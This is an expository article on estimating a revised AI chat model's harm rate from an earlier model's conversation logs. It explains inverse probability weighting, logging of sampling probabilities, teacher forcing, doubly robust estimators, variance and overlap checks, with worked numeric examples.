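# Estimating a new AI model's harm rate from an earlier model's logs with partial-match weights

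## The harm rate to be estimated, and what old logs can say about it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision-making system would perform from data that a different system collected. Its main tool, inverse probability weighting, comes from survey statistics and medicine and was later adopted for search engines and online advertising. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that the approach is most useful where trying out the new system would be impractical or unethical. Developers of conversational AI face that situation whenever they revise a model. They want to know how often the new model will do harm before any user talks to it, but the records they have in quantity come from the model it will replace.

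Suppose a team runs a chat service and has logged a million conversations with its current model. A grader (a person or, more often, a language model) has marked each one harmful or not. The team has trained a revision that refuses fewer requests, and must decide whether to release it. Real studies have used logs of this size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. Harm in such data is rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The most common severe problem in its scheme, a reply that could badly distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 760 of the team's million.

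### The quantity wanted

The *context* is everything the system receives before it acts, such as the conversation so far and the operator's standing instructions. The *action* is what the system does in that context. A team can define it coarsely (refuse, answer, hand off to a human) or finely (the exact text). The *outcome* is 1 if a fixed labelling procedure marks harm and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. This definition suits language models because they usually sample their text at random. The old model, which produced the logs, is the *logging policy*, and the revised model is the *target policy*.

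*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies the standard set-up to a real chatbot in a small trial. The context was the conversation history, the user's traits and recent results from the system's tools. Each action combined which tool to use, if any, with whether to reply concisely or in detail. One outcome was the user's rating from one to five stars. Seven students rated 280 turns, far too few for firm conclusions about any policy.

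Write $x$ for a context, $a$ for an action and $D$ for the distribution of contexts that the service meets. Let $\mu(a\mid x)$ be the logging policy's probability of an action, $\pi(a\mid x)$ the target policy's, and $h(x,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in context $x$ earns a harm label. The harm rate of the target policy is then

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)\Big].$$

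The harm rate is the average chance of harm over many contexts drawn from the service's traffic, with the new model choosing what to do in each. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, define the value of a policy in the same way for any reward. They point out that this value is counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would have happened if the target policy, here the new model, had chosen the actions when the log was recorded.

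The team has to fix the unit of counting for the harm rate to be meaningful. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the last response, whereas Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations, and a long conversation offers many more chances of harm than a single reply. The labelling procedure must also stay the same for both models. Williams and colleagues froze each grader's prompt before making their estimates and reran the same graders on real traffic after release. A frozen grader can still be wrong, so $H(\pi)$ is strictly the rate at which graders apply the harm label, which may differ from the rate of actual harm.

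### Why the obvious shortcuts fail

The old model's harm rate can be a poor guess for the revision's, though it is the easiest one to make. As an invented example, suppose that refusals never do harm, the revision answers everything, and the traffic is as follows.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Old model answers | Revision answers | Harm when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
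| Risky | 10% | 20% | 100% | 5% |

In a million conversations, the old model does harm 810 times on ordinary requests and 1,000 times on risky ones, a rate of 0.18%. The revision would do harm 900 times on ordinary requests and 5,000 times on risky ones, a rate of 0.59%. The plain average of the log is a good estimate of the old model's rate, $H(\mu)$, but not of the revision's rate, $H(\pi)$, which the team asked about.

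The size of the error depends on how much the new model differs from its predecessor. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls direct averaging of old records severely biased. The OpenAI data are more favourable to it. Williams and colleagues compared the previous model's rate with forecasts made by regenerating responses with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the previous rate was closer in 9 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and over all categories together they found no evidence that their forecasts were better. However, among the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer in 8. The previous rate is therefore a reasonable guess when little has changed, but the team is making the estimate to find out whether that is the case.

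Keeping only the records in which the old model did what the revision would do still underestimates the harm rate. In the example, that leaves 830,000 answered requests with 1,810 harms among them, or 0.22%, well under half the true figure. The estimate is low because the old model answered risky requests less often than other requests, so they make up 2.4% of the answered records but 10% of the traffic. Calculating the harm rate for each kind of request separately, then combining the two rates in the proportions of the traffic, corrects this and gives 0.59%. Weighting each answered record by the inverse of its chance of having been answered, so that a risky request counts five times, gives the same result. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) proves that the two procedures are equivalent.

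That repair worked because the table listed the one feature that mattered. Real logs may not list every such feature. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that users of Microsoft's Bing search engine clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the system had predicted many clicks for the first (7.5%) than when it had predicted few (6.2%). When the pages were split by the predicted clicks for the second advertisement, the relation reversed in both groups, to 4.8% against 5.1% in one and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other. This is probably because people who search with a purchase in mind click more on everything. The paper adds that another, unknown factor might reverse the result again. Matching similar records is therefore not enough, and the analyst also needs to know how likely the old system was to act as it did in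 each context. For a language model, that probability can at least be recorded.

### What reweighting assumes

Knowing those probabilities is enough only under four assumptions.

*Consistency* means that the logged outcome is the one the same action would have under the target policy. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* describes it as a ban on hidden versions of a treatment with different effects. A chat service violates it if the log records both a curt refusal and a refusal with a helpline number as "refuse", and the revision only ever gives the curt one. This assumption is harder to satisfy for chat models than for pills, because a tablet is the same whoever prescribes it, but two models answer the same question with different texts. The 5% in the table came from the old model's answers, so it is the wrong number if the revision's answers are more careful or more detailed.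 Defining the action as the exact text solves this problem, but the old model will hardly ever have written the text that the revision would write.

The next requirement is that *no hidden cause* influences both the action and the harm. Suppose the service applies stricter settings to users it suspects are minors but doesn't log that suspicion. Age then affects both how often the model refuses and how often users come to harm. The same problem can arise when users choose between models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, who may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries higher. The requirement is easier to meet for language models than for doctors. A doctor notices things that never reach the chart, whereas a model's reply depends on its input and on random sampling, so logging the complete input rules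 out a hidden influence on the action. The complete input includes retrieved documents, stored memories and any changes to the operator's instructions. In a conversation of several turns, the requirement must hold at each turn, given everything up to that point. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) states it this way for courses of medical treatment.

*Overlap*, also called positivity, requires that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take in a given context. If the old model always refused to explain how to pick a lock and the revision explains it, the old logs contain no record of what follows from the explanation. Agarwal and Kakade note that where two policies systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, a bias on the order of $\varepsilon$ is in general unavoidable. Because harm is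 rare, even a small $\varepsilon$ can produce a bias larger than the harm rate being estimated.

The last assumption is a *stable mix* of users and requests. Logs from July will mislead a team that releases its revision in September, when students return with their homework. Agarwal and Kakade note that an off-policy estimate describes the period of the log, and predicts later results only if the distribution of contexts stays the same. That distribution was not entirely stable in the OpenAI data. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts contributed to that variation. The revision can also change the mix, because users adapt to it. A trick that gets one person past its refusals may spread through a forum and change what thousands of others type. Bottou and colleagues call the assumption that there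 is no such feedback an isolation assumption, and recommend scrutinising it constantly because it is true only up to a point.

Analysts cannot tell from data alone whether these assumptions hold. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, they usually have to defend the assumptions using theory and knowledge of how the records were produced. Hernán and Robins's textbook describes the assumptions as "often heroic" in observational studies. A developer is better placed than most observers to defend them because it built the router, wrote the instructions and chose what to log, but that knowledge does not extend to the users.

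### Where the method comes from

The weighting goes back to *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952), which dealt with surveys in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. A household with a one-in-ten chance of being selected represents ten households, so it counts ten times. In a model's log, the records in which the old model took a particular action correspond to the sample, and the probability of that action corresponds to the chance of selection.

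Medical researchers extended the idea to sequences of decisions. Wang and Tom credit Susan Murphy and James Robins with pioneering the study of optimal dynamic treatment regimes, rules for choosing each treatment from the patient's history so far. A conversation has the same structure, since each reply depends on everything before it. Partial weights also have a medical source. In *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025) object that standard weighting keeps only patients whose full treatment matches the regime under study and discards those who departed from it slightly. They include such patients at a reduced weight.

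Search and advertising companies had a more commercial motive. At Bing, a controlled experiment on a proposed change typically took a couple of months and used up scarce traffic, so Bottou and colleagues asked how the system would have performed if a different scoring model had been running when the existing data were collected. Researchers have since asked the same question about language models. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) try to evaluate a newer model using a limited number of human labels on an old model's responses, often without access to the probability that either model gave to a response.

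### Outcomes that can be regenerated and outcomes that cannot

For part of the problem, a chat developer can rerun old cases with the new model, much as if a doctor could send last year's patients back to try another drug. The team gives the new model the *prefix* of a logged conversation, meaning everything before the response under evaluation, and passes its response to the grader. If harm is defined as the grader marking the response, the team then has the outcome for the new model's own response and doesn't need weights to correct for the old model's choices. It doesn't need to correct for hidden traits of the user either, because a grader that reads only the prefix and the response has no access to them.

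Logs may not show what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues separate the *potential* for harm, which a grader can judge from the text, from harm that occurred. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it. A team can't use user approval as a substitute, because in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

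A team could try to simulate the user too, with a second language model. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users become distorted and less varied when the assistant's policy changes, as it does when a new model replaces the old one. The other option is to predict the outcome. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta predicted whether users would return within six hours of a conversation, which nobody can observe for an unreleased model. They trained a classifier on logged returns and applied it to the candidate models' responses. The raw classifier score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 later comparisons from randomised experiments. After Li and colleagues calibrated the scores against earlier experiments, there were no such errors. They measured engagement, not harm, but the result is a reason not to trust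 a predictor trained only on the old model's logs. Meta still treats the randomised experiment as the standard for launch decisions.

Jin and Syrgkanis formalise the distinction by splitting evaluation into generating outputs, which a developer can do by replaying old contexts, and scoring them, which may depend on real people. A hidden trait of the user may affect both the choice of model and the score. In that case, replay and a small randomised experiment are enough to recover each model's true value if the exchange is a single round and the experiment covers the kinds of output the models produce. The confounded observational log can then reduce the estimation error, but it cannot replace the experiment, however large the log is.

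How much reweighting the team needs therefore depends on which harm it wants to measure. If an automatic grader can score the text, the team needs little or none, apart from any correction for a changed mix of requests. If only human experts can judge the text, labeling the revision's responses takes much more effort than generating them, so the team has reason to reuse labels from the old model's responses, as Xiang and colleagues do. The log records outcomes such as a complaint to the service, or a dose that someone took after reading an answer, only for the old model's responses. To estimate the revision's rate of such harms, the team must reweight those records, trust a model that predicts the outcome, or release the revision to a random share of users and count the harms.

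## The strict-match estimate: defining actions, recording probabilities, weighting the logs

Before reweighting its logs, a team has to decide when the old model's action counts as the same as the new model's. Under the simplest rule, *strict match*, the team uses a logged record only if its action is exactly the one the new model would take in that context. How many records qualify depends largely on how the team defines an action.

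### Choosing the action

Treating the exact text of a reply as the action ensures consistency but leaves almost no matching records. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ different replies of length $T$, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ replies of just ten tokens. A model that samples its text also has no single reply to match, so the team would have to compare the two models' probabilities for each logged text, and small per-token differences compound. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the ratio for the whole reply is about 0.00004.

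Sorting replies into classes, such as refusals and full answers, produces many more matches, but it weakens consistency. If $c$ stands for a class, the weighted estimate settles on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\,\bar h_\mu(x,c)\Big],$$

where $\bar h_\mu(x,c)$ is the harm rate of the *old* model's replies in that class. The estimate therefore reflects a change in how often the model refuses, but not a change in how careful its answers are.

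Classes also lack a ready-made probability. To find the exact chance that a model refuses, a team would have to add the probabilities of every possible text that counts as a refusal. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives this sum for agents whose raw output a program converts into one of a few permitted actions, and calls it intractable for free text. Its likelihood-based comparisons instead use the probability of the logged action's standard wording, which leaves out every other wording. A team that can still run the old model can instead generate 100 replies to the same context and count the refusals. A sample of that size is enough to tell a 50% chance from a 20% chance, but not 1% from 0.1%.

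A decision made by the software around the model is often the easiest action to work with. The software might send a fixed refusal, hand the user to a human, or choose between two system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model). It picks from a short list, and the team can program and record the probability of each choice. If the model itself stays the same, the replies that follow a given decision come from the same distribution under the old and new systems, and consistency holds. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes an application of this kind that assisted technical support staff. The context was the dialogue so far, the action was a pointer to a possible solution, and the outcome was whether the user asked for a human. However, the team can evaluate only changes to the decision. It cannot use a log of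 handoffs to estimate how a retrained model's own replies would affect users.

### A real case from health coaching

Ozolcer and Bae evaluated decisions of this kind in their chatbot trial. Each action combined one of four tool options (web search, code, email or none) with one of two reply styles, so there were eight possible actions. They kept the underlying language model fixed. The log held 350 turns from 23 sessions, including the 280 rated turns.

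The system had not recorded the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae trained two classifiers to predict them from the context, one for the tool and one for the style. They multiplied the two predictions to get a logging probability for each action. The calibration error, measured as the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for style. They also *clipped* the importance weights, lowering any above 50 to 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

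The researchers compared four rules for using tools. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. But never using a tool scored higher than always using one on both of the separate measures, with 0.328 against 0.229 for tool success and engagement, and −0.623 against −0.654 for user satisfaction. The order reversed because the combined score weighted these measures differently for users with low and high health literacy, so the recommendation depended on how the researchers combined the outcomes. Constant tool use also looked harmful to users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, whose estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standardised units lower than with no tools, but the study had only seven people divided into four such groups.

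Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately and do not claim an unbiased value for a whole conversation. They also acknowledge that reconstructed probabilities can bias the results, a problem they could have avoided by recording the probabilities when the system made its choices.

### What to log

Agarwal and colleagues built a service at Microsoft for collecting this kind of data. For every decision, it stores the context, the action, the probability of the action and the outcome. The service records the first three when the decision is made, because reconstructing them later can go wrong in several ways. For example, if the log holds only a pointer to a database entry, another process may update the entry before anyone reads it. A chat service that stores only a link to the user's memory file has the same problem.

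Overrides cause a less obvious error. Editors of the MSN news site sometimes overruled the algorithm by locking a story in place. Typical systems log only the editors' choice, so the recorded probability belongs to a different action. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* also lists human overrides and missing probabilities among the practical obstacles. In a chat service, a safety filter might override the model by replacing its reply. The team should log the original reply, the replacement, and the rule that triggered the filter.

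The waiting period before recording an outcome needs to be the same for every action. If complaints about full answers arrive within a day and complaints about handoffs take two weeks, a log closed after three days makes handoffs look safer than they are. Microsoft's service waits the same amount of time after every action before it attaches an outcome. The wait was ten minutes for clicks on MSN, but it may have to be weeks for harm.

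When the action is a text, the team must record its probability under the sampler as it ran, which serving software may not provide by default. Suppose the model's raw probabilities for the next token are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Temperature* is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Many services then truncate the list, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together reach 90%. This removes the least likely token and rescales the other two to 0.8 and 0.2.

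By default, vLLM, a program for serving language models, returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, according to its user guide. In the example, the log would show 0.3 for a token that the service chose with probability 0.2, and over hundreds of tokens such errors multiply. The `processed_logprobs` setting returns the final values instead. The sampler's documentation lists steps that can change a token's probability before that point, including lists of allowed and banned tokens, repetition penalties, temperature and truncation. When the temperature is practically zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the logging policy is deterministic and its log holds no information about any alternative.

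Many services also route requests between models. The log should identify the model that replied, since recomputing a probability with a different model would give the wrong weight. The team may use the probability from the model that replied or the average over the models the router might have chosen. Both give an unbiased estimate under overlap, but the average is safer because it requires only one of those models to have had a chance of writing the text. If the action is the choice of model, the relevant probability is the router's probability of choosing that model.

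Finally, each record must include the model version and the system prompt version, because an edit to the prompt changes the probability of every reply. Agarwal and colleagues store an identifier for the policy that made each decision, and they seed the random number generator so that engineers can reproduce the choice. A team can pool logs from several old versions if every record contains the right probability.

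### Recovering probabilities by teacher forcing

A team that kept the texts but not their probabilities can often recompute them if it still has the old model. It feeds the model the logged context and reply together. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the team reads off the value for the token that actually came next. This technique is known as *teacher forcing*, because the model has to continue from the given text instead of from its own choices. For a reply $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the probability of the whole text is the product

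$$\mu(a\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The team repeats the calculation with the new model and divides. If the old model gave the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.18. If the new model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.108, and the importance weight is 0.6. For long replies the products become too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice the team adds logarithms:

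$$w=\exp\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})-\log\mu(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big]\Big\}.$$

Both models only have to score the logged reply, which is much quicker than generating a new one. The conversation format, system prompt, temperature and truncation must be the same as when the service ran. Even then, the division into tokens can differ, because the software may merge the end of the prompt with the start of the reply. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* had to align the tokens at that boundary. Its logs also came from a model that always chose the most likely token, so the recomputed probabilities were only proxies for those of the policy that produced the logs.

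When a model writes out hidden reasoning before it replies, the probability of the visible reply is harder to compute because it is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to that reply. A team that has logged the reasoning can avoid this sum by treating reasoning and reply as one long action, but the extra length makes the weights more uneven.

Outside researchers may be unable to do any of this. Landesberg and Narayan reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models. Fireworks AI was the only host of open-weight models they found with reliable support. A developer scoring its own models doesn't face that restriction. Landesberg and Narayan still had to drop 39 of 5,000 prompts because of missing or invalid probabilities. The values a team does obtain can also be inaccurate.

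### Weighting the matching records

In a hypothetical example, a service has logged 100,000 conversations with people in distress. It had enough counsellors for one conversation in ten, so its software handed each user to a human with probability 10% and otherwise let the model answer in full. The new system always hands users to a human.

| Old system's action | Conversations | Harm rate | Harmful conversations |
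|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in full | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Handed off | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.85% | 1,850 |

The old system's harm rate is 1.85%. To estimate the new system's rate, the strict rule keeps only the 10,000 handoffs and counts each one ten times, because each conversation had a one-in-ten chance of being handed off. The 50 harmful conversations among them then count as 500 out of 100,000, for an estimated harm rate of 0.5%.

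In general, let $d(x)$ be the action that a deterministic new system takes in context $x$, let $y_i$ be 1 if record $i$ has a harm label and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be the number of records. The strict-match estimate is

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=d(x_i)\}}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i .$$

The numerator is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the old system's probability of the action it took, which statisticians call the *propensity*. Since the propensity does not depend on the new system, a team can evaluate several candidate rules on the same log. Agarwal and colleagues show that an error bound covering all the candidates grows at most logarithmically with their number.

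The calculation is simple here because the old service handed users off at random, which in effect gave it a small trial of the new system. The calculation also assumes that a handoff is the same action under both systems, and the new system could easily break that assumption. The 0.5% comes from a period when counsellors saw a tenth of these users. If the service sends them all of these users without hiring more staff, people will wait longer, and a handoff will no longer be the same action. The calculations below assume that staffing keeps up.

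### When the new model samples its replies

A new model that chooses at random has no single action $d(x)$ to match. Agarwal and Kakade extend the method by first making a strict-match estimate for each possible action, then averaging these estimates according to how often the new model would take each one:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{IPW}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=a\}}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

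Only the logged action contributes a non-zero term to the inner sum, so each record's weight is the new model's probability of that action divided by the earlier model's. If the revised service handed off 60% of the time instead of always, each handoff in the log would have a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each full answer 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The estimate would be 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.1%. For a deterministic system, the ratio reduces to the strict-match weight.

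The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated logs is the true harm rate. The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,y\mid x]=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,h(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,y]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)\Big]=H(\pi).$$

The cancellation in the first line requires correct logging probabilities and overlap, and using the same $h(x,a)$ for both models relies on consistency.

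If a conversation has several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights for each decision. The medical version of the estimator that Si and colleagues start from does the same. If the old service had decided three times whether to offer a handoff, with a 10% chance of offering one each time, only one conversation in a thousand would match a system that always offers one. Each matching conversation would have a weight of 1,000.

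### Normalised and doubly robust forms

The weights have an expected average of 1, but in any real log the average differs a little by chance. The *self-normalised* estimate corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose chance had produced 10,300 handoffs with 52 harms. The ordinary estimate would be 0.520%, and the normalised estimate would be 0.505%, the share of handoffs that ended in harm. The normalised estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. Unlike the ordinary estimate, it can never exceed 100%.

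The normalised estimate also cancels some errors in the logged probabilities. Su, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CAB*, work out how such errors bias the ordinary estimate. If the logged handoff probability is 10% but the true one was 8%, the ordinary estimate comes out 20% too low. In 100,000 logged cases, there would be about 8,000 handoffs and 40 harms, and weighting each harm by ten gives a rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5%. The normalised estimate is still 40/8,000, or 0.5%. It cannot correct an error that affects some contexts more than others, such as a handoff probability that was actually higher at night.

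The *doubly robust* estimate adds a model $\hat h(x,a)$ that predicts the chance of harm, and uses the weighted records to correct the prediction:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat h(x_i,a)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the predictor gives every handoff a harm rate of 0.8%, the first term is 0.8%. The harm rate in the matching records is 0.5%, so the correction is −0.3 points and the estimate is again 0.5%. If the predictor is right but the weights are wrong, the errors $y_i-\hat h$ still average zero for each action in each context, and so does the correction. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the predictor or the weights are accurate. If both are wrong, as with a prediction of 0.8% and the mistaken 10% propensity, the estimate is 0.56%.

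Training the predictor on the same records used to correct it would undermine this argument. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual solution, which is to split the log in half, train a predictor on each half, apply each predictor to the other half and average the two results. When the action is free text, the first term can't be computed directly because it sums over all possible replies. Xiang and colleagues' version of the estimator takes the correction from labelled replies by the old model but applies the predictor to replies generated by the new model, so the team has to run the new model.

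Su and colleagues show that prediction alone, weighting alone, the doubly robust estimate and an estimator called SWITCH are all special cases of one general formula. SWITCH uses the weighted records for actions with small weights and the predictor for the rest.

### How precise the estimate is

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, because a few records can dominate it. The *effective sample size* measures how evenly the records count:

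$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the handoff example, 10,000 records have a weight of 10 and the other 90,000 have a weight of zero. The weights sum to 100,000 and their squares to 1,000,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000, the number of matches. When the nonzero weights are unequal, the effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of records that have them. For example, if 9,999 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 10,000, it is about 4. The effective sample size is calculated from the weights alone, so it doesn't show how many harms the estimate is based on, which is only 50 in the handoff example.

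The standard error of the strict estimate, which is the typical size of its random error, is the same as for any proportion observed in 10,000 cases:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005\times0.995}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0007,$$

or 0.07 percentage points. That is good enough to distinguish 0.5% from the old rate of 1.85%. It is also about as precise as a live trial of the new system on 10,000 conversations would be.

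A general formula shows what happens when matches or harms are rarer. Let $p$ be the match probability and $h$ the new system's harm rate, both the same in every context for now. The product $w\,y$ equals $1/p$ with probability $ph$ and is zero otherwise, so its average square is $ph\times 1/p^2=h/p$. Subtracting the square of its mean and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat H)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{h}{p}-h^2\Big)\approx\frac{h}{p\,n}.$$

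The variance is proportional to the harm rate divided by the match probability. The estimate's relative error, which is its standard error divided by $h$, is about $1/\sqrt{nph}$, where $nph$ is the expected number of harmful matches. With 50 expected harmful matches, the relative error is about 14%, however many other records the log contains. In the table, the harm rate is fixed at 0.5% and the log size at 100,000 conversations.

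| Chance that the old system handed off | Matching records | Expected harmful matches | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 250 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the standard error is larger than the harm rate, and the log is more likely than not to contain no harmful matches.

Real systems rarely hand off with the same probability in every context. When $p$ varies, the first term of the variance becomes the average of $h/p$ over contexts, so a small group of conversations can account for most of it. Suppose 5% of the conversations involve an acute crisis. In these, the old system handed off only 1% of the time, and 4% of handoffs end in harm. If the other 95% are as before, the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.16 points, and the crisis conversations account for about four-fifths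 of the variance.

A doubly robust estimate helps little in the original example, even if its predictor gives the correct risk of harm for every conversation. Nearly all the random error comes from which few conversations end in harm by chance, and predicting the same 0.5% risk for each doesn't identify them. If all the harm fell in a recognisable tenth of conversations, with a risk of 5% there, the correct predictor would reduce the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.069 percentage points.

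Wang proves that the worst-case error of inverse probability weighting is within a constant factor of the best possible when contexts are varied and the analyst assumes nothing about the outcomes beyond limits on their size and variability. A method that gives weight to the 90,000 full answers can therefore improve on the strict estimate only if it assumes something about how the harm from a full answer relates to the harm from a handoff.

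## Checking whether the old model ever did what the new one will do

If matching records are scarce because the old model seldom did what the new one will do, a larger log solves the problem. If the old model never did it, more logs won't help, and any estimate depends on what the team assumes about actions nobody has observed. A team should therefore check how much the two models' actions overlap before it chooses an estimator. The result determines whether the team can rely on the weights alone, has to add an assumption, or needs new data.

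*Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) distinguishes random from structural violations of overlap in medical records. A violation is *random* if every patient could have received the treatment but, by chance, nobody of a certain kind in the sample did. It is *structural* if some patients could never have received it, for example because a protocol rules the drug out for them. If the log of the service that handed users to a counsellor with probability 10% holds only 30 late-night conversations about medication, there is a 4% chance ($0.9^{30}$) that none of them led to a handoff. A few more weeks of logging would probably fill that gap. If a staffing rule excluded late-night users from handoffs, the violation would be structural and more logging would not help.

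Much of the check can be done without harm labels, using only the logged actions and their probabilities. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested such checks on policies that decide which candidates receive a limited resource. Making the logging policy less random barely reduced its overlap with the target policy as long as both favoured the same choices. When they favoured different choices, less random logging raised the share of test settings with a bias above 10% from 8% to 32%. So logs from a nearly deterministic old model may be good enough for evaluating a revision that mostly agrees with it, but not for evaluating one that reverses its refusals.

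### Actions the old system could never take

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls complete overlap *full support*. A chat service can fall short of it in several ways.

An old model that always picked the most likely token could give only one reply to each prompt. Truncated sampling also rules out replies, because it limits each choice to a list of likely tokens. Suppose that 1% of the tokens the new model writes fall outside the list the old sampler could choose from. If such tokens occur independently, only 13% of 200-token replies ($0.99^{200}$) contain none of them. The old service could not have produced the other 87%, however similar the two models' raw probabilities are, and a log of those probabilities would not show this.

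Fixed rules give some responses zero probability across a whole topic. If the old software always sent a standard refusal when a user mentioned an overdose, the log has no data on what happens when the model answers. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) considers logging policies that choose at random for some people and deterministically for others. A chat service that samples its replies but applies fixed rules to sensitive topics fits that description fairly well. Its log can have excellent overlap on cooking questions and none on overdoses.

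New tools have the same effect. If the revision can send email and the old model could not, no logged action includes a sent email. A team could remove the zero by labeling replies both with and without a sent email "answered in full", but this would replace the overlap problem with a consistency problem, because the team would be using harm rates from replies without email to predict harm from replies with it.

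Matsouaka and Zhou recommend estimating effects only where overlap is sufficient, but acknowledge that this changes both the population and the quantity estimated. In medicine the change is often harmless. In their example of a breastfeeding study, the effect on infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed is irrelevant. But a revised chat model will answer the requests that the old rules blocked, and those are likely to be the riskiest. A harm rate for the remaining traffic is still useful if the team reports how much traffic it left out and tests the new model on that part separately.

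### Probabilities that shrink with length

A service that samples from the full vocabulary gives every text some chance, but for long replies that chance can be too small to be of any use. Let $r_t$ be the new model's probability of the $t$-th logged token divided by the old model's. Under the old model this ratio averages 1, and its average square is 1 plus its variance. If the average square is $m$ at every position, whatever came before, the weight of a reply with $T$ tokens satisfies

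$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}[r_1^2\,r_2^2\cdots r_T^2]=m^T.$$

Since the weights average 1, a large log of $n$ records has an effective sample size of about $n/m^T$. If the weights are unrelated to harm, the variance of the estimate is roughly $m^T$ times the variance from $n$ equally weighted records.

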